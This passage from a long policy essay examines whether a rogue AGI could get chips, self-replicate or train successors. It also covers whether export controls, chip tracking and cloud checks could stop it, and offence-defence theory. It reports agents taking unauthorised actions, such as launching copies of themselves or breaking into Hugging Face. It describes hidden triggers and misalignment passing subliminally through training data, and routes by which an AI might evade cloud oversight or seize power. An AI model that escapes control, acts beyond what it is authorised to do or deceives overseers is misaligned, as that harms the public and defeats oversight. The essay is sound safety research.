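People can also order an AI to build a more powerful one. In the discussion under *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, one commenter expects that an AI will be able to take over the world before it can make a more powerful AI that perfectly shares its values. The commenter doesn't find this comforting, because developers will use any AI that can improve AI to do so. Salib accepts that people might push ahead by themselves. He also says that his argument doesn't cover narrow research tools that have no concept of their own goals, and that using them to improve AI is a serious danger.

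### Agents that are only doing their job

Suppose a company asks a weakly aligned agent to reduce the cost of answering customers' questions. The agent might decide that a specialised model would be cheaper, write training examples for it and train it on rented chips. Programmers do this every day, and it is usually harmless. It becomes dangerous if the agent retrains a copy of an AGI, because the person who asked for cheaper customer service may never learn that a second version exists.

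An agent might also go beyond what its user would allow. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train AIs to be very aggressive about finishing their tasks, which could lead an AI to launch unauthorised copies of itself without any wish to rebel. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were not training a new AGI, but the incident shows that agents can take serious unsanctioned action together.

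A weakly aligned agent is unlikely to train an AGI from scratch by accident, since somebody would have to pay for millions of chip-days. A more realistic danger is that people approve the training run, leave most of the work to AI and don't check it well enough. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that more automation could make accidents, misuse and misalignment harder to spot and introduce flaws that are hard to notice and reverse.

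In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 isn't hostile, but it builds a successor, Agent-4, that turns against its makers. Agent-3 mostly does what it is told, though it is dishonest about things its training can't check. It makes some effort to align Agent-4 with the company's rules, but fails for the same reasons as the human staff, who can't tell whether their methods have worked and don't want to give up performance for safety.

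### Traits that pass through training data

An AI that writes training data for another model may also pass on traits that nobody intended to pass on. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their basic experiment:

1. Tell a model that it loves cats, for example. This model is the teacher.
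2. Have the teacher write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers, and remove any answer that refers to cats.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what is left. About 10,000 examples are enough.
4. Ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student names the teacher's animal much more often than before, although the teacher's data contained only numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in a small Qwen model from Alibaba. They also transferred misaligned behaviour this way.

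Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Prompting or training a teacher to love cats slightly changes everything it writes, including its numbers. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its weights tend to move towards the teacher's in other respects too. This tendency is absent when the student starts with different weights, and they found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

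Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried traits that are more complicated than a favourite animal and matter more. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, which raised its accuracy to 95.2 per cent. A student that learned only from the teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In another experiment, the teacher always tried to cheat in a chess game that it could not win fairly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

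They also gave a teacher a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. The student saw only numbers, but then answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when a request contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's. A hidden rule like this matters more for safety than a love of cats, because a tester who used only men's names would find nothing wrong.

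In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, one student model learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, explaining 38 per cent of their variation, compared with 92 per cent for its teacher. This worked only when the student had access to the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. A student trained on the teacher's ordinary text learned the right format for its answers but nothing about the task. A company that sells access to its AGI can withhold those probabilities, but an AI training its own successor would normally have them.

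Traits can survive several rounds of this. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, used its numbers to train a fresh copy, used that copy's numbers to train the next, and continued for ten generations. The first copy mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of its answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent, a loss of about a tenth per generation. Before the owl training, the original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed traces of the preference, so a behavioural test can miss a trait that is still there. The rates may be higher than usual, though, because they chose two of their three starting models for producing a lot of usable data.

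Some researchers doubt how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights.

Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in the comparison group did. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in starting weights and order of training data, only 19 per cent of students passed that test, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies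 Subliminal Learning* (2026) used larger models and a million number sequences written by a Qwen model that preferred cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a student based on Meta's Llama did so in a few per cent.

Ordinary text seems to carry traits between different models better than numbers do, and filtering it may not help much. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences passed through plain paraphrases that showed no visible sign of them, even when the text expressed the opposite view. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), an AI filter removed 15 to 20 per cent of the training samples, but given equal training, students trained on the filtered data were as misaligned as those trained on unfiltered data, though less misaligned than their teachers.

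People who let an AI help train its successor therefore can't find every problem by reading the training data. This effect is less useful to an AI that wants a successor with its own goals, because most of these experiments lost a large part of the trait, and an AGI's goals are presumably harder to pass on than a liking for owls. For the same reasons, an aligned AGI's good values would probably reach a rival's model only faintly, if at all.

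### Running copies and training a new system

In the earlier example, training the first AGI took 1.6 million H100s and cost $25 billion, while each running copy needed ten chips. At the same rental prices, running a copy would cost about $70 an hour. A rogue AI that could do a skilled professional's work might earn that much, but it could hardly earn $25 billion for another training run without attracting attention.

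A rogue AI would probably have to use whatever chips it could get in many different places. This would hinder training much more than running copies, which can coordinate by exchanging text. In training, the chips all work on one set of weights and have to combine their calculated changes after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per change, that is two terabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours to carry it, and a large run has tens of thousands of steps. Inside a data centre, many much faster links share the load.

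Memory is also a problem. Stored at one byte per weight, the finished model fits on about 13 H100s. Training usually needs around 16 bytes per weight because it involves storing extra numbers for each one, so every site that trained the whole model would need about 200 H100s. Sites can exchange changes to the weights less often and in compressed form, and these methods may improve, but training would still need a very large total number of chips.

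With 1,000 H100s, a rogue AI could run 100 copies of itself at once. Repeating the original training run on those chips would take almost 400 years, even if they were all in the same building. So an escaped AI is much more likely to copy itself than to build a new AI. The copies would have the same values as the original, unless further training changed them. Copying would also avoid most of the alignment problem that Salib describes.

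In *AI 2027*, even a government that steals an AI's weights is held back by a lack of chips. China steals Agent-2, but its researchers progress at only half OpenBrain's speed, mainly because they have half as much compute, and the gap then widens.

A misaligned AI inside a leading company is in a much better position. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25 per cent for their experiments, and it also pays for the training runs. Agent-4 therefore does not try to escape from its data centre. As long as people trust it, they will have it design the next model and the chips to train it. American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI could get compute another way, by escaping and offering its services to a foreign government in return for protection. It would then depend on that government's chips and goodwill.

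### Tests of self-replication

In 2023, METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities an AI agent would need to acquire and manage resources, avoid shutdown and adapt to new problems. METR (2024) described how agents with these abilities might spread outside anyone's control and cause harm.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such abilities separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, acquiring money or chips, starting the model on new machines and keeping it running there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what the best systems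 can do now.

AISI nevertheless judged the 2025 models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified, and a real attempt would require an AI to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. An AI with an independent 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The true chance was probably lower, because the models did best at obtaining money and chips and struggled to start themselves on new machines and stay there. But an AI that failed unnoticed could try again. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that AISI had also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

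None of these tests measures whether an AI could train a more capable successor. An AI that only copied itself could still train one eventually if nobody stopped it, because the compute needed for an AGI keeps falling. If that requirement fell sixfold a year, then after three years the rogue AI with 1,000 H100s could match the original AGI's capability with a training run lasting a little under two years. If it fell only threefold a year, the same run would take about 15 years. Both figures assume that the chips work as efficiently as they would in a single data centre, but chips scattered across many places would be less efficient.

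## Whether chips can be found and access to them cut off

AI chips are easiest to control before they are sold, because only a few companies can make them. After the sale, a chip may pass through distributors, server makers and cloud companies in several countries, and its final user may live on another continent.

| Stage | Who can act | What they can do | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML and a few other toolmakers | Refuse to sell or service machines | Machines that customers already have |
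| Manufacture | TSMC, memory makers, packaging firms | Turn away unapproved designers | Orders from front companies |
| Sale | Nvidia, other chip designers, export officials | Require a licence that names the buyer | Resale |
| Location | Chip designers, inspectors | Check that the chip is where the buyer said | Who uses it |
| Data centre | Owners, inspectors | Count chips, monitor power and network traffic | The purpose of the work |
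| Rental | Cloud providers | Identify customers, close accounts | False identities, hijacked accounts |

### Machines, factories and Chinese production

ASML and TSMC could stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips if their governments told them to, although existing chips would keep working for years. The United States already has some export controls on chip manufacturing, set by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Its next major rule on manufacturing, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), made factories and packaging firms check their customers more closely. Since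 November 2026, they have also needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless BIS rules recognise the designer as approved or authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This makes it harder for a banned company to order chips through a front.

Machines already in China are harder to deal with, but they need maintenance. The Match Act, one of three chip bills before Congress in late 2026, would make toolmakers get American permission before servicing restricted machines. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that an earlier version would have banned such servicing outright. ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

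China also makes its own AI chips, though far fewer than it wants. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. A former congressman who opposes new controls writes in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year. Hudson says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, Huawei's half-year shipments equal about 70,000 to 115,000 Nvidia chips, so the Institute for Progress's full-year estimate may be somewhat low. On either figure, Chinese output is a few per cent of American output.

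The former congressman argues that controls will drive customers away. In 1998, he voted to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. Haishi Li, an economist quoted in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), similarly says that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole Chinese market to themselves. But those chipmakers already had more orders than they could fill, so extra demand will not quickly raise their output. Paul Triolo, a consultant also interviewed by Pak, thinks supply could start to catch up in 2027. If it does, a worldwide limit on AGI would depend more on the Chinese government's cooperation, since neither ASML nor TSMC could cut off an independent Chinese supply.

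### How many chips there are and who has them

Chip counts usually use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running because new chips take time to install. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese firms owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

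In an emergency, the US government could reach most of the world's AI compute by giving orders to five companies. The remaining 29 per cent is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the 1.6 million H100s that trained the hypothetical first AGI in 90 days. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, 7,500 H100s would be enough three years later, or about one in 2,700 of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

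Estimates of China's computing power vary with what they count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two. The first adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing rented from Western clouds, and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second estimates how much computing China's AI companies need for their work, and comes to 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second analyst acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's figure of 5 per cent amounts to only about a million H100-equivalents. Smuggled and rented chips probably account for much of the difference.

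### Smuggling

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

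Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, it estimates the true figure at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

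The chip analysts SemiAnalysis later estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China (reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the rate for Amazon's cluster, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher.

Few of these chips have led to a known prosecution. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went on to DeepSeek. American officials have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the US trade blacklist, and that the Commerce Secretary has been criticised for this.

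If one organisation had all 660,000 smuggled chips in one place, it could repeat the first AGI's training run in about seven months. This suggests that it is hard to keep compute from a determined state. It is weaker evidence that a treaty including China would fail, because the smugglers faced an enforcement office with very few staff and very little money, and their customers' government did not want to stop them. Large Chinese data centres would be much easier to find if Beijing were helping.

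Governments also change their minds about which chip sales to forbid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to approve sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. By November, Nvidia had stopped selling them there. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill before Congress, would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

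### The American rule on remote access

A company that cannot import a chip can often rent one abroad. Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. BIS tried to close this gap with the rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit is 12 million "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number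 it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed for ordinary training, in one year they could do

760 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is almost half the estimate for GPT-4 and more than nine times the size at which MIRI would ban training runs. A developer could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on these chips in less than five months. Training the hypothetical first AGI, at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would take more than 500 years. The rule thus lets developers train useful models but not frontier ones.

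BIS anticipated some ways around the limit. Separate data centres count together if they share work as a single unit. An operator that already has the chips may need authorisation if it starts renting them to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. If a data centre can't or won't supply the information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a forbidden use. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt.

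The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients that meet reporting requirements. BIS chose these countries because it thinks chips there are more likely to end up with forbidden users.

In the same document, BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but the government never enforced it. The new rule does not replace the control on weights, so preventing them from being copied, which is the cheapest way to get another AGI, now depends more on how well companies guard them.

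It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell companies that export rules did not cover computing services. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it that authority. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions on remote access, so Congress may settle the question.

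The rule seems to have affected business immediately. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud deals that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to do more of their training in China and use foreign data centres for inference.

The US government wrote this rule to hold back rival states, and it does very little about small groups or rogue AIs. A group headquartered in France, or a rogue AI that set up a company there, could rent far more than 760 H100s without coming under the limit. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low", since the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence. The limit is low for a business selling computing to China, but 760 H100s would be a great many for a group retraining a stolen AGI.

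### Checking where a chip is

Officials could catch many smugglers if chips could prove where they were. GPS is unsuitable because its signals don't get through data-centre walls well and are easy to fake. The leading alternative, which Grunewald describes, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which proves that the reply came from that chip.
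3. The server measures the time for the round trip.
4. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance is at most half that time multiplied by the speed of light.

Suppose a buyer has promised to keep a chip in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow reply is less informative because a busy network can cause the same delay. A smuggler can make a chip look further away, but making it look nearer would require extracting its key or defeating the check in some other way.

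The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building. If a chip never replies, officials know something is wrong but still have to look for the chip. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) observes. A rogue AI would most likely run on rented or hijacked chips that were still where they should be, so a location check would find nothing wrong.

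The cost is small. Grunewald's institute estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the price of 80 to 400 H100s. Updating the chips' software might cost less than $1 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says prototypes already work on H100s.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" based outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software runs on the customer's servers and reports to a service that Nvidia manages. For the two newest generations of chips, it also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips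 and that Nvidia will inspect some sites in person. Nvidia gave no starting date and hasn't announced penalties for customers who refuse. So far the software covers a very small part of the world's stock of AI chips.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by legally requiring some form of checking. According to Eastland, the necessary congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to put it in the final version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts. The three measures had not yet become law, but they probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

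In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, reads the version that a House committee approved in March as letting the Commerce Department choose among several methods, of which signal checks are only one. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in an earlier version described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Another permitted method is a "periodic" inspection of the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, and that nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for this reason. The objection seems right, though the department could make its inspections unannounced.

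Chip companies have opposed the Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm his account. The announcement about Fleet Intelligence, less than three weeks later, makes it harder to believe that tracking is infeasible.

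A better objection is that foreign buyers may not trust the chips. They may suspect that a chip that reports its location also reports other things, or that the US government could use it against them, and they may buy from Huawei instead. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. The signal method doesn't reveal the data a chip is processing, but customers can't verify this unless independent experts can examine the software. For now, buyers who want the best performance have few alternatives, so the risk is greater in the long run than in the next year or two.

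### Telling training from inference

A government that bans large training runs but lets people use existing models must know what each data centre is doing. Power records and chip counts show how much computing a data centre can do, and some governments have begun to collect them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

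Training and inference also produce different patterns of network traffic and power use. In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange weight updates, which creates heavy, regular traffic inside the building. Power use tends to rise and fall as the chips calculate and wait in unison. During inference, small groups of chips can work separately, and the load varies with customer demand over the day.

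Training a model across groups of chips requires far more traffic between them than using it does. Suppose a group of chips serves 1,000 people at once and writes 50 word fragments a second for each. At four bytes a fragment, its answers take up 200 kilobytes a second. At that speed, sending the two terabytes of changes from one training step of a trillion-weight model would take 116 days. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within small groups of chips and only slow ones between groups. People could still use existing models, but ordinary large-scale training would be almost impossible.

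Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model writes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model grades them before the weights change. Writing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing. An inspector who looked only at network traffic might mistake part of a training run for normal service. An operator could also add false traffic or vary the power use to disguise the work.

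Records of training runs would make cheating harder. A developer could save the weights at regular intervals and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors could later pick a short stretch of the run, repeat the calculation from one saved copy and check whether it produced the next. If the declared work accounted for all the chips' computing time, none would be left for a secret run. This depends on an accurate count of the chips, and inspectors would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, or a trusted machine that could examine them without passing them on.

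### What chips can already do

Recent Nvidia chips have the secret keys that location checks need. They can also confirm that they are genuine and running approved low-level software, and report their temperature and power use. Some can encrypt data while they process it, which protects customers but can also hide the work from the data centre's owner.

Other mechanisms are only proposals. In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent chips without a proper export licence from starting up. A stricter design would let each chip do a fixed amount of computing and then stop until an authority renewed its permission, so a stolen chip would soon become useless. Designers could also build the limits on connections between groups of chips into the hardware.

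Nvidia says its chips contain no "kill switches" and argues against adding them. An attacker who obtained the authority's keys could switch off other people's chips or renew a rogue AI's permission indefinitely. A chip's owner can also study and alter it in private for years, so the mechanism would have to resist physical tampering as well as hacking.

New requirements would take time to reach most chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each year's sales make up 60 per cent of all chips sold by the end of that year. If every new chip had a licensing mechanism from a certain date, 60 per cent of the stock would have it after one year, 84 per cent after two and 94 per cent after three. The old chips would still work, and those sold by the end of 2025 could carry out twelve training runs the size of the hypothetical AGI's at the same time. A government that waits until an AGI exists before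 it changes the design of chips will therefore be several years late, unless it also collects or registers the old ones.

### Training runs over many sites

Large developers already spread single training runs over more than one building. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in several data centres connected by its own fast network. A limit on each owner or connected network would cover a project like this, but a limit on each building would not.

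Training over the ordinary internet is harder and has so far produced much smaller models. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips across three continents. Each site trained its own copy and combined its changes with the others' only periodically, which greatly reduced the traffic between sites. The model learned from about a trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per fragment, its training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. Later public projects have trained larger models over the internet, but they are still far behind the frontier.

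Splitting a run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. To hide 1.6 million H100s in groups of 16, the most that MIRI would allow without monitoring, a developer would need 100,000 sites. It would also have to buy the chips without raising suspicion and keep everyone involved quiet. If the run needed only 7,500 H100s, the developer would need about 470 sites, which a state or a large criminal organisation might manage. Limits on each site therefore work well while an AGI takes very many chips. Once it takes far fewer, authorities would have to track individual chips from the factory onwards, and look for unusual purchases and network traffic as well as large buildings.

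### What cloud providers could check

For a rogue AI, renting chips would probably be easier than buying them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Customers don't have to wait for delivery, and an AI can rent and use the chips entirely online if the provider never asks to meet anyone.

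The American rule requires exporters and data centres to find out who owns their customers. To stop a rogue AI from ordering computing power, a provider would have to confirm that a real person had placed the order and would be accountable for its use. It could require an in-person meeting for large orders, check where the money came from and confirm that the customer's company did real business. Banks make similar checks to prevent money laundering.

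Such checks would be most useful against a large training run. At the rental prices in the earlier examples, 760 H100s cost about $46 million a year, which is enough to justify a provider spending some time checking the customer. Running one copy of an AGI on ten chips costs about $610,000 a year, an ordinary bill for a small software company. A rogue AI could open modest accounts with many providers, who would have to share information to notice that the same customer was behind them all. Sharing it would reduce honest customers' privacy, and customers refused by other providers would go to the least careful one.

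An AI could also pay a person to rent the chips for it, or deceive them into doing so. Smugglers find people willing to run shell companies, and an AI with money could probably do the same. Or it might break into an account that had passed every check years before. Providers would therefore need to keep watching for sudden changes in how customers use their accounts, and to have someone on duty who could call the customer and suspend the service. Once suspicious, a provider can suspend an account within minutes, far faster than police could seize a machine, though by then the AI may have copied itself elsewhere.

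None of these checks applies to an AI inside a company that owns its chips. A misaligned AI working for a leading developer would have no rental account to close, and its training runs would look like the company's own work. The company's staff would have to detect the problem themselves, or let outside inspectors look for it.

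## Whether defenders could stop a hostile AGI once it is running

If controls on chips fail, defenders may have to stop a hostile AGI that is already running. Their chances of success depend partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attack or defence is cheaper in a given kind of conflict. For wars over territory, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence is cheaper. A hostile AGI could choose among many kinds of attack, each with its own ratio.

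### When defenders would have to strike first

Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, asks when defence would be so hopeless that somebody has to carry out a pivotal act before a hostile AGI exists. He calls the essay "semi-half baked", but it states the conditions more exactly than most writing on the subject. He concludes that defenders must strike first if there is a means of attack that

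- favours either the attacker over the defender or the cleverer side over the better-supplied one, and
- is cheap or quiet to develop and use.

Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, because a country can do little about a launch except threaten to retaliate. But building them requires scarce uranium and a long, complicated process, so other states can notice a weapons programme and obstruct it. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two panes of glass, a ban would have very little chance of working.

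Tyre's other example is Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins from them, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture builds microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. The materials might cost a few hundred dollars, and the hard part is knowing what to order. Nobody has built anything like this. If machines that destroyed the attacking ones were just as easy to build, the example would no longer be a reason to strike first.

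Tyre illustrates the advantage of intelligence with two AIs that fight each other with drones. One is 50% more intelligent than the other, and he asks how many more drones the less intelligent one needs to compensate. If twice as many are enough, the aligned side's larger resources should protect it from a somewhat more intelligent enemy, but they won't if it needs a thousand times as many.

A worldwide ban could work against weapons that are expensive and easy to spot, but governments would have to predict each new weapon before an AI invented it. Tyre adds that a world capable of this could simply ban AGI.

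If no means of attack meets his conditions, he thinks a large number of roughly aligned AIs could defeat even the most powerful system, provided that system isn't too far ahead of the next best and the AIs don't conspire. Each AI would then have a reason to help punish aggressors, since it would expect to lose if it attacked others itself.

### The attacker picks the field

Tyre expects some means of attack to meet his conditions because the attacker can choose any of them, while the defender has to be ready for all of them. If defence takes fewer resources than attack in 99 fields but more in one, the attacker will choose that one. Similarly, a clever AI would look for the contest where cleverness matters most, and could use what it gained there to get ahead in the others.

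New technology also keeps changing the balance between attack and defence. Mounted knights dominated European warfare until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. Tyre expects AIs that do science and engineering to bring such changes every few months, so even if defence had the advantage at first, it would probably soon lose that advantage.

A reader objected that few weapons in history have won wars outright. Russia could choose how to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. German submarines did great damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war. Tyre says he is uncertain what to make of this and suggests two explanations. One is that aggressors usually want to take something from their victims, not annihilate them, so they hold back their most destructive weapons. The other is that when one side has an overwhelming advantage, the war ends quickly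 or never starts, so the wars people remember are the evenly matched ones.

The point about annihilation is good, because an AI with no use for people would not need to hold back. The point about memory is hard to test, because it explains why the evidence is missing. Tyre's argument also assumes the attacker knows which field is open to attack. An AI might have to probe many defences to find out, and each attempt could expose the AI.

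He also describes a slower kind of takeover. If greater intelligence gave no large advantage in any kind of contest, a hostile AI could spend months or years making money on the stock market or selling better products, and attack only once it had more drones than everyone else. That would give defenders much longer to notice and respond.

### One undefended field

Barten and Martin make a similar point with what they call the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in just one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, good defences in other fields do not help. For example, an AI might escape from its developer, persuade somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fire the weapon once and threaten to fire it again. The theorem is true almost by definition. The important unknown is how many fields are both winnable and sufficient for a takeover.

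Barten and Martin give their own view of the present balance in several fields:

| Field | Who has the advantage now | What AI might add to attack | What AI might add to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attack, strongly | New pathogens, designed quickly | Faster detection, vaccines that spread from person to person |
| Cyber | Attack, moderately | Automatic discovery and use of software flaws | Automatic repairs, mathematical proofs that code is sound |
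| Persuading the public | Unclear, perhaps attack | Propaganda in huge quantities | Tools that check claims and detect manipulation |
| Persuading one person | Unclear | Arguments tailored to that person's weaknesses | A trusted AI adviser |
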